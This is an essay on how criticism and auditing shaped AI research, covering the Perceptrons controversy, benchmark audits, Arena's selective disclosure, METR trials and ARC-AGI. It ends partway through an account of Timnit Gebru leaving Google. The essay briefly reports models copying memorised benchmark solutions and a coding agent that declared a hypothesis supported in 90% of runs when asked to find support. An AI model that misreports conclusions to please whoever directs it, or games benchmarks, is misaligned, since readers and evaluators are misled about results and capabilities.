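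In the popular account, *Perceptrons* destroyed neural network research. Funders moved to symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules, and neural networks languished until a better training method became widely known in 1986. On this account, a clever attack on an immature idea delayed modern AI by more than 15 years.

Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, examined this account in "A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy" (1996). He found that Rosenblatt and his colleagues already knew about the limits of simple perceptrons and had tried and failed to train networks with more layers. Several groups had begun to leave the field before the book came out, while symbolic AI was attracting money and talent. The idea that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks hopeless took hold during and after the dispute,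 and it suited symbolic AI researchers. A few people in the United States, Finland and Japan kept working on neural networks throughout.

The book's text supports Olazaran. Minsky and Papert proved results about simple perceptrons, then gave their opinion that the extension to more layers would be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Few people took up the problem. In 1974 Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, described a way to train the middle layers, but hardly anyone noticed for about a decade.

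The proofs were productive criticism because anyone could check them and they showed researchers what was missing. Much of the harm came from people who treated the guess as if it had also been proved. Their behavior resembles an information cascade, though some researchers were probably also conforming to a majority that controlled the jobs and grants.

Critics still bear some of the blame. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been some hostility behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money from going to work they saw as misguided. They were competing for the same funds. People who think criticism slows innovation can also argue that influential critics will always have readers who exaggerate what they proved. That is a fair point, but symbolic AI was the majority view, so having fewer critics overall might have made it even more dominant.

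A British case shows more directly how criticism can cut funding. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. His report, which the council published in 1973 with replies from AI researchers, found that the field had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on toy problems failed when the number of possibilities grew too large. Support then shrank to a few universities. People often treat this report as part of the history of neural networks, but Lighthill mainly attacked general-purpose robots and the symbolic programs behind them, and was kinder to research that used computers to study the brain. His report slowed some work on the symbolic approach, which had crowded out neural networks.

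After their revival in 1986, neural networks fell out of favour a second time. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers preferred methods with clearer mathematical guarantees, and neural-network researchers found it harder to publish. From 2004 a Canadian research institute funded a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a public contest for labelling photographs. Its five guesses per photograph missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, and opinion changed quickly. A contest with a fixed scoring rule helped them more than silence from their critics would have, though such tests have their own problems.

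The earlier neglect probably delayed the 1986 training method by some years, but it is much less clear that it delayed the 2012 breakthrough. Krizhevsky's network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two powerful graphics chips, and neither the photographs nor the chips existed in the 1970s.

### What happens when a star dies

The history of one field cannot separate the effect of criticism from the effect of a dominant group, but a study of many fields comes closer. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared the small research areas where these scientists had worked with similar areas whose eminent scientists were still alive.

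After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the area, and people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Many of these newcomers came from outside the area, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited. Because the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of the science, the star's presence probably held the newcomers back.

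Azoulay and his colleagues found little sign that star scientists had blocked outsiders directly by controlling journals or grant committees. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leader, and after the star's death they entered the field less readily where the star's former collaborators were close-knit or held influential positions. The outsiders may have expected harsh criticism, in which case fear of criticism did slow new ideas. But the star's own ideas also went unchallenged, and more open criticism of them might have partly opened the field before the star died. The study covers only the life sciences, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive for AI, where a lab's founder may have far more control over money than any biologist.

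### Zollman's network model

Kevin Zollman's model, which the discussion of stubborn minorities introduced briefly, isolates the danger of agreeing too soon. He set it out in "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" (2007). Researchers choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with some degree of confidence in the new method, and the model then repeats the same steps:

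1. Each researcher uses whichever method she currently thinks is better.
2. She sees how often it succeeded.
3. She learns the results of the people she is connected to.
4. She revises her confidence using all these results, according to the rules of probability.

When researchers already know how well an old method works, they learn something only by testing a new one. If they all come to doubt the new method, they stop testing it and never find out if they were wrong.

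Suppose, for example, that an old method works 50% of the time, and a new one is known to work either 55% or 45% of the time. The true figure is 55%. Three researchers think the new method is better with confidence 55%, 58% and 65%, so each tests it ten times. They get 4, 4 and 5 successes, which is slightly unlucky. By Bayes' rule, each researcher multiplies her odds that the new method is better by 0.55/0.45 for every success she hears of and divides them by the same number for every failure. If they share all their results, their confidence falls to 35%, 38% and 45%. All three then return to the old method, and nobody keeps testing the better one.

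Now suppose they do not talk at first. The two unlucky researchers' confidence falls to 45% and 48%, and they give up. The third saw as many successes as failures, so she stays at 65% and continues. Suppose she runs 100 more tests and gets 55 successes, the average for a method this good. When the three then pool their results, their confidence rises to between 80% and 86%, and all of them adopt the better method.

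Zollman ran thousands of simulations with a much smaller gap between the methods. Groups where everyone heard from everyone agreed fastest, while groups where each person heard from only two neighbours took longer but settled on the better method more often. In a later paper, "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), he found that researchers who begin with very strong opinions also keep both methods in use, even when they all share everything. That supports Popper's concession about dogmatic scientists. But groups with both strong opinions and little communication did badly because they disagreed for too long.

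The case of stomach ulcers fits the model. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) recount how an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause. Research on the idea nearly disappeared until a few dissenters produced decisive evidence for it in the 1980s. Singer and Garzino Demo recommend that communities divide the work, with some members staying close to the evidence and others pursuing long shots. This is similar to Rowbottom's answer to Kuhn and Popper.

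Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with a wider range of settings in "In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?" (2017) and found that sparse networks were better only when the problem was hard to learn about, with few researchers, few tests and a very small difference between the methods. Otherwise the fully connected group was about as reliable and reached agreement sooner, because more tests make misleading results rarer. In the example above, a method that works 55% of the time produces more failures than successes about 26% of the time with ten tests. With 1,000 tests this happens less than 0.1% of the time, so there is almost no misleading evidence to spread.

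AI research includes both kinds of problem. Thousands of people can test a small change to a program cheaply and repeatedly, and they lose little by sharing everything. But only a handful of companies can afford to test a new way of training the largest models, each may get only one try, and the results are hard to compare. It may then be worth paying a few groups to continue with an approach the others dropped.

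The researchers in Zollman's model only report their results honestly and do not criticise one another. The damage comes from everyone reacting to the same early results. Enthusiasm over a lucky early success can do similar damage by drawing everyone to a worse method. The model is a reason to protect a variety of methods, which critics of the majority help to supply.

### A break-even calculation

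A company deciding whether to have its projects reviewed faces a more practical question than Kuhn and Zollman did, and simple arithmetic can help answer it. In this invented example, a review takes 0.5 weeks and one project in five has a serious flaw. Reviewers catch half of these flaws, and each one they miss adds 12 weeks to the project later. They also raise a false alarm about one in ten sound projects, and each false alarm wastes 2 weeks.

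- The average saving per project is 0.2 × 0.5 × 12 = 1.2 weeks.
- The average cost is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.1 × 2) = 0.66 weeks.

Review saves about half a week per project. The table shows how far each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, before review took more time than it saved.

| Quantity | Starting value | Review loses time if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the review | 0.5 weeks | above 1.04 weeks |
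| Chance of a serious flaw | 20% | below about 11% |
| Share of flaws that reviewers catch | 50% | below 27.5% |
| Cost of a flaw found late | 12 weeks | below 6.6 weeks |
| Share of sound projects wrongly flagged | 10% | above about 44% |
| Cost of a false alarm | 2 weeks | above 8.75 weeks |

Several small changes together can also make review take more time than it saves. This happens if the review takes a full week and reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound projects, which raises the time lost to review to 1.32 weeks. A slow committee that objects to a lot of things could easily be this bad. But a quick check by someone who knows where the flaws usually are would save many times as much time as it took.

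The time lost to a false alarm explains much of the disagreement about neural networks. Two weeks is a reasonable estimate of that loss if an objection leads to an extra test. If it leads a funder to cancel a sound project, the loss may be years, far more than the 8.75 weeks at which review stops being worthwhile. Companies and funders can therefore welcome objections to early research but make it hard for one objection to end a cheap project.

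Competition changes this calculation less than one might expect. If a close rival makes every lost week more harmful to the company, that applies both to the weeks it spends on review and to the weeks it would lose to a late flaw. Review stops being worthwhile only if a week lost before launch matters about 1.8 times as much as a week lost afterwards (1.2 ÷ 0.66). That could be true for a company racing to be first in a new market, but it is less likely for one that expects to release another model in a few months.

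A company may also rush because other people will bear the consequences of its mistakes. If the company bears less than 55% of the 12 weeks lost to a late flaw, or 6.6 weeks, review slows the company down even though it saves time overall. A rival that ignores its critics might win this way without being more innovative.

The calculation does not work for irreversible harm. It averages over many projects and counts every loss in weeks, so time saved on one project makes up for time lost on another. No number of saved weeks makes up for a death, and a company cannot recall a dangerous model once outsiders have copied it. The chance of such an event is also very uncertain. Suppose a disaster counts as a million lost weeks and reviews would prevent one disaster per 100,000 projects. A review is then worth 10 extra weeks per project. If reviews would prevent only one disaster per 100 million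 projects, each is worth less than two extra hours. No one has the data to choose between these figures.

Andreessen's claim that people will die if AI is delayed is also about irreversible harm. If AI will lead to treatments that save many lives, delaying them by half a week for review will result in some deaths. But a serious flaw that takes 12 weeks to repair would delay the same treatments longer, so his premise alone is not enough to decide whether to skip the review.

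## What testing AI's claimed abilities did to progress

AI researchers have been checking one another's claims in public for half a century. In 1976 Drew McDermott, then at MIT, published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" in a newsletter for his colleagues. He complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then took the name as evidence of what the program did. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling such a routine G0034 instead, to see whether its author could still convince anyone that it understood something. He also objected to people describing a grand system after building only a rough first version, because other researchers then avoided a problem that looked solved. He wrote that AI was "starving for a few carefully documented failures".

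Nobody measured what McDermott's essay changed, but it didn't end the habit he criticized. In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still used his phrase to describe a current fault.

"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, collects reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Leakage happens when information about the answers gets into a model's training and makes its test score too high. For example, a program that predicts high blood pressure will score misleadingly well if the patient records list blood-pressure drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan also rechecked studies of civil war in which complex models had seemed to predict outbreaks much better than logistic regression, a statistical method several decades old. Once they corrected the errors,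 the advantage disappeared. The uncorrected results had given political scientists a reason to spend time on complicated methods that were no better.

### Two coding tests and three audits

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and runs hidden tests on its repairs. OpenAI thought many of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 it had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became the ones companies quoted when they launched models that could program.

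In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, its own benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems were faulty. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

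The audit covered only problems that models tended to fail, so the fault rate for the whole set is lower. Still, it found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it covered (59.4%), and those 82 are 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score was about 84%. The best model already had 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

The same audit also found a problem that inflated scores. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions, which they must have seen in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, or about six percentage points on a 500-problem test. Nobody could say whether this leakage raised scores more than the bad tests lowered them.

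OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, which made the test, had advertised it in *SWE-Bench Pro* as measuring "true generalization over memorization". The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outside programmer published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems made with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The programmer found that many of the tests hardly checked the feature they were meant to check. One set of tests dated from before the project's programmers had fixed a mistake, so a correct answer would fail. The programmer begged people not to switch. In the same discussion, someone who had audited all the problems reported that 15% to 24% were unsolvable and that the people who ran the benchmark had not replied when told.

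Later in 2026 OpenAI audited the 731 public problems itself. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and retracts the recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

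This is uptake in Longino's sense, and unusually frank, since a company seldom withdraws its own advice. It was also slow. An outsider had made the main point within a day, in a form anyone could check, and other companies kept reporting the score. The findings of the two audits differ somewhat. The outsider thought lenient tests were the most common fault, while OpenAI's engineers chose them as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. The difference matters because lenient tests raise scores and strict ones lower them.

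Even a fair test can pass work that a professional would reject. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of the open-source projects to judge AI and human repairs as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, so METR scored the models relative to that figure. A model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that models scored about 24 percentage points lower on this scale than on the automatic tests. The models could not revise their work after comments, as a human programmer normally would, so the gap partly reflects how the study was set up.

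### The mathematics test with wrong answers

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from experts and kept mostly secret to prevent leaks. OpenAI paid for the set and has exclusive access to part of it, which gave others reason to examine the results closely. The serious fault, however, was in the problems, 7% of which Epoch estimated to be erroneous at release. In October 2025, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious.

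In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* recorded 135 corrections and 12 removals among 350 problems (42%). Some of these errors were probably minor. Even so, the original estimate of the error rate was too low by a factor of about six, and the experts who wrote and vetted the problems had missed most of the errors.

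The errors had probably made AI look weaker than it was, since a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. The October essay had estimated that models could solve at most 70% of the problems, set aside 10% as faulty and concluded that models could not solve the other 20%. Some of that 20% may also have had wrong answers in the key. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier. Epoch had corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems originally in that tier, so that score would have been very unlikely without the fixes.

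Epoch AI has since added a test based on unsolved problems from a public list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The test has no answer key that could leak or contain errors, and a computer can check some of the proofs. Epoch gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By late October 2026, people or machines had solved 17 of the problems.

### The best of 27

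Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings, and companies advertise their models' rankings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies had been testing many versions privately and publishing a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. This selective disclosure can raise a score even when none of the versions is better than the others.

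Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one score has a 97.5% chance of being less than 19.6 points too high, so the chance that this holds for all 27 is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. The top score is therefore at least 19.6 points too high about half the time, and 20 points too high on average.

The error shrinks as the number of votes grows. When two models are equally strong, the measured share of wins after *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, and one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points. The standard error is therefore about 10 points after 1,200 votes and about 5 points after 4,800. The table gives the average exaggeration in points.

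| Equally good versions tested | About 1,200 votes each | About 4,800 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect, putting it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used for the table gives about 14. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did exaggerate the effect, mentioning a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Ten equal versions would produce a 100-point gain only if the error in each score were about 65 points, far more than Arena's scores show. LMArena also correctly pointed out that new votes after release gradually remove the inflation, but a company gets most of its publicity at launch.

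Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap was within the expected noise, but a company that may publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This case is easier to defend because, as the unsigned technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues, one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model.

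A version of a model that wins votes isn't always better at other things. In April 2025 the model behind one of Llama 4's Arena scores turned out to be a special version that Meta had tuned to please voters. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena's operators faulted Meta for not making this clear and promised to change the rules. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and others could check their claims, whatever their motives.

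LMArena adopted some of the recommendations. By September 2025, its policy labelled the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes came in, and committed LMArena to publishing a list of retired models. A later policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires companies to confirm in writing that the version they tested is the one they will release. The critics had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of private versions. The September policy did neither, and it let companies withdraw a model during testing. Willison complained that Arena's first replies did not address the main point, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best.

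### Programmers who thought they were faster

All these tests measure AI working alone, but METR's best-known criticism concerned people working with it. "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity", published in July 2025, describes a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools.

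The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

The sample was small, and the plausible slowdown ranged from about 2% to about 39%. The programmers also knew their own code so well that they had little to learn from a model. The trial therefore could not show that AI slowed programmers in general, and METR did not claim that it did. The more useful finding is that people who had just done the work were wrong about whether a tool had helped them, so testimonials from satisfied users, including those inside the labs, are weak evidence.

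METR began a second round with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 in "We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design". Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It concluded that programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that it could not tell from its data how much more and needed a different kind of experiment.

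The 19% slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025, so it does not show how current tools perform. The second round does not prove a large gain either. There is no sign that the first result discouraged programmers from using AI, and by the second round many would not give up the tools even for a paid experiment.

### ARC-AGI and the sceptics

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) that benchmarks mostly reward skill that developers can increase with more training data. He thought a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. To measure this, he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable.

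This turned Chollet's complaint into a goal researchers could work toward. The scores supported him for years, then rose quickly. He and others responded by building harder versions through what is now the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes verified scores. The third version consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends partly on how many moves a system needs compared with a person.

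| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 contest; about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024; 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Below 5% | 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026; 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September |

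GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the third test on the same day. The difference came from the software around the model, which for the higher score included features OpenAI had designed to manage the information available to the model. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, while OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. In September 2026, critics of AI capabilities still had claims to test, even though Astra was far stronger than any model they had faced two years earlier.

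Chollet himself had been too pessimistic. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention away from other ideas. Six months later o3 beat the earlier scores by a wide margin. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance and said people would have to revise their intuitions. In his defence, o3 worked through long chains of reasoning before answering, which the models he had criticised did not do. Many people who quoted him had dropped this distinction and concluded that the whole approach had failed.

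A careful sceptic in mid-2024 could have said: "No model available today scores above 50% on the hidden ARC puzzles. I expect this to remain true of models that answer at once. I think there is a 30% chance that some other kind of system will pass 75% by the end of 2025. If one does, I will stop saying that the field is stuck." The sceptic would have specified the test, the date, the kind of system and the result that would make them drop their claim. Anyone could later have checked which parts of the prediction were right and which were wrong.

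Epoch's October 2025 essay on FrontierMath came close to this standard. It made a claim only about "today's models" and explained in advance how to interpret a later jump in scores. If newer models solved only problems that some model had already solved once, they had become more reliable, but if they solved new ones, they had become more capable. The rise in scores in 2026 therefore did not refute the essay's claim. The essay's weak point was that its author had to trust the answer key.

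### A track for refutations

McDermott wanted researchers to publish their failures, and machine-learning conferences still give them little reason to. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues proposed a remedy in "Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a 'Refutations and Critiques' Track". The big conferences accept thousands of papers a year after a quick review, and some are wrong. A researcher who finds an error has no official place to report it and earns little credit. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted conferences to review critiques by their own standards and publish them alongside new results. As an example, they included a critique of a paper that a leading conference had selected for a talk that year.

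Research outside AI suggests that criticism often goes unnoticed, which keeps it from redirecting later work. "Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones" (Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, 2021) looked at studies in psychology, economics and general science that other teams had tried to repeat. After a failed attempt, only about 12% of the papers that cited the original study mentioned the failure.

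A special track could also attract people with grudges or make critiques easy to ignore. Strong critiques can already get into the ordinary programme, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* did in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. NeurIPS also accepted the proposal for the new track as a position paper, but there is no clear sign that a major conference has since set up such a track.

Researchers increasingly hand analysis and checking to AI agents, which could narrow the range of criticism if the agents all think alike. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lists "convergent thinking" as a danger but does not measure it. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, data that 73 human teams had used to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and ran each agent 20 times.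 Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. But when the researchers told the agents to look for results supporting the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90% while its estimates hardly changed, so a reader who saw only the conclusions would have been misled. People had already chosen the one question studied, so the experiment cannot show whether agents would narrow the choice of questions. Agents also seem to be somewhat lenient critics, since those in OpenAI's second audit confirmed 200 broken problems where engineers found 249. On FrontierMath, though, AI found many errors that the experts had missed.

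### Slower, faster or elsewhere

These cases do not show how criticism affected the speed of AI research, because nobody can observe the same field without the critics. Scores kept rising after every audit, so the audits did not halt progress, though they may have slowed it slightly. The rising scores do not show that criticism helped either, because companies were spending far more on computing over the same period.

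There is better evidence that criticism redirected work, because the organisations announced the changes themselves. OpenAI dropped two benchmarks, Epoch repaired one and built another, Arena changed its rules and METR redesigned its experiment. These changes all concerned how people measure AI, and it is less clear whether they affected how anyone builds it. ARC-AGI probably influenced development to some extent, since OpenAI included public ARC puzzles in o3's training, but a company may train on a popular test without changing its wider plans.

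Audits plausibly speed up research by sparing people dead ends, but this is an inference. Checking does seem to take little work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect problems, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took two hours, the total was about a year and a half of one engineer's time, for a test that much of the industry was using. To find out what such audits are worth, a conference could audit a random sample of accepted papers, publish the results and compare what other researchers did next with the audited and unaudited work.

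Benchmark errors could affect safety as well as the speed of progress. OpenAI uses measurements of coding ability when it decides whether a model is safe to release. A benchmark that rejects correct work could lead the company to treat a model as less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

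## Talking only about the exciting parts

Companies tested many private versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score. Each published score was a real measurement, but readers got the wrong impression because they could not see the others. Publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones is called selective disclosure, and it can affect research papers, product announcements and interviews as much as scores.

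A company can disclose selectively without lying. If it announces that its model passed one exam and omits four that the model failed, the announcement is still true. Companies may also keep good news secret for safety or trade reasons. A lab that discovers a cheaper way to train models may hide it from rivals, and a lab whose model can explain how to make a dangerous virus should keep the explanation secret. An enthusiast may talk most about what interests her but would answer frankly if asked about the model's faults.

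One way to tell secrecy from selective disclosure is to ask whether the lab would have published the opposite result. A lab that would have held the paper back whatever it found is keeping a secret, while one that would have published a flattering result from the same study is disclosing selectively. Managers may not know the answer themselves, since they can nearly always find a legal or commercial reason to hold back a paper they dislike.

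### How unfavourable results drop out

Before the public hears of a result, people have to choose to do the study, approve it for publication, and decide that it is worth publicising. A mild preference for good news at each stage adds up. Suppose a lab could do 100 studies of its products, half of which would turn out favourable, and that unfavourable studies are somewhat less likely to pass each stage.

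| Stage | Favourable studies | Unfavourable studies |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers could do | 50 | 50 |
| Researchers do | 40 | 25 |
| Reviewers approve | 36 | 15 |
| The company publicises | 18 | 3 |

A member of the public sees 21 studies, of which 86% are favourable. This imbalance didn't require a cover-up. The approval stage had the smallest effect, raising the ratio of favourable to unfavourable studies by a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.6 for the choice of studies and 2.5 for publicity. Disputes that reach the press are mostly about approval, because a rejected paper has an author who can complain, while a study that nobody proposed leaves no record.

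### Why silence should give a company away

Economic theory suggests that selective disclosure should not work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if buyers treat silence as bad news, sellers will disclose nearly everything. Suppose five companies have each had a model tested on office work, with scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. Each company can either publish its true score or say nothing.

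1. If no company publishes, customers expect the average score, 60. The companies with 80 and 100 can charge more by publishing, so they do.
2. Customers now know that the silent companies scored 20, 40 and 60, an average of 40. The company with 60 publishes.
3. The remaining two average 30, so the company with 40 publishes.
4. Customers can work out that the last silent company scored 20.

This reasoning depends on customers knowing that every company has a score. Suppose there are also five companies that never ran the test, whose models are just as good on average, and that customers cannot tell who ran it. If the companies with 20 and 40 say nothing, customers see seven silent companies with an average score of (20 + 40 + 5 × 60) / 7, or about 51. The company with 60 still publishes, but the company with 40 would lose money by doing so. The worst company sells its model as though it had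 scored 51. The companies that never tested also lose, because customers suspect them of hiding a bad score.

AI companies are usually in this second situation. A lab can run hundreds of internal tests, and outsiders often learn only about the ones it mentions. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) starts with the example of a company selling shares. Its officers show investors an audited financial statement, a forecast that its bankers have reviewed and an impressive demonstration of new technology. An investor would notice if the audited statement were missing, but she can't know how many demonstrations failed before the one she saw.

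The theory also assumes that customers are suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player knew a piece of information and could reveal or withhold it. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and they judged fairly accurately how others would react. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their mistakes. They knew that the first player had the information, so people will probably do worse when they don't know whether a test took place.

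### The certainty trough

Selective disclosure can also mislead people inside a company, because executives, sales staff and investors mostly see the results that others have chosen to pass on. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers guided nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew the weaknesses in them. For instance, the United States tested its missiles over the Pacific, but would have fired them over the Arctic in a war with the Soviet Union. Supporters of rival weapons also doubted the figures. The most confident people managed or promoted the missiles but had not done the measurements. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough", because uncertainty is high among people close to the work, lower among its users and managers, and high again among outsiders.

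Many of the people who build AI are worried about it, but this doesn't contradict MacKenzie, because worry is different from uncertainty. A researcher who is sure that AI will soon surpass humans and cause a disaster is both worried and confident. A large survey suggests that many builders are unsure. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. As a group, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the equivalent date for automating every occupation at 2116. The two questions are so similar that a group with settled views would have given much closer dates.

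Jensen Huang and Geoffrey Hinton fit the pattern. Huang, who sells chips to the labs, sounded far surer about catastrophe than Hinton, who helped invent the methods. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fit it less clearly. They run companies that make the technology, and Amodei was a researcher himself, yet both speak confidently about how powerful it will become.

People close to the work can be overconfident too. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who interviewed climate scientists, argued in 2005 that some climate modelers had trouble seeing their models' faults because they had put years of work and their reputations into them. Scientists who studied the atmosphere by observation were often more doubtful about the models. The experienced programmers in METR's trial also misjudged whether AI had sped them up. MacKenzie's pattern probably holds better for the faults of an existing model, which its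 engineers see every day, than for forecasts about future models, which nobody has measured. A lab could test this pattern by asking engineers, managers and sales staff to predict a range for each test result, then checking how often each group's ranges contain the result.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Google's search engine already relied on a language model at the time. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), a draft warned that large language models use a lot of energy and money, and learn from too much text for anyone to check for racism and other abuse. It also argued that they draw effort away from systems that might understand language, and that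 they write well enough to fool people.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both sides' emails. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before a conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. Managers then ordered her to retract it. They would not say who had objected, and at first offered only to have her manager read her a confidential document.

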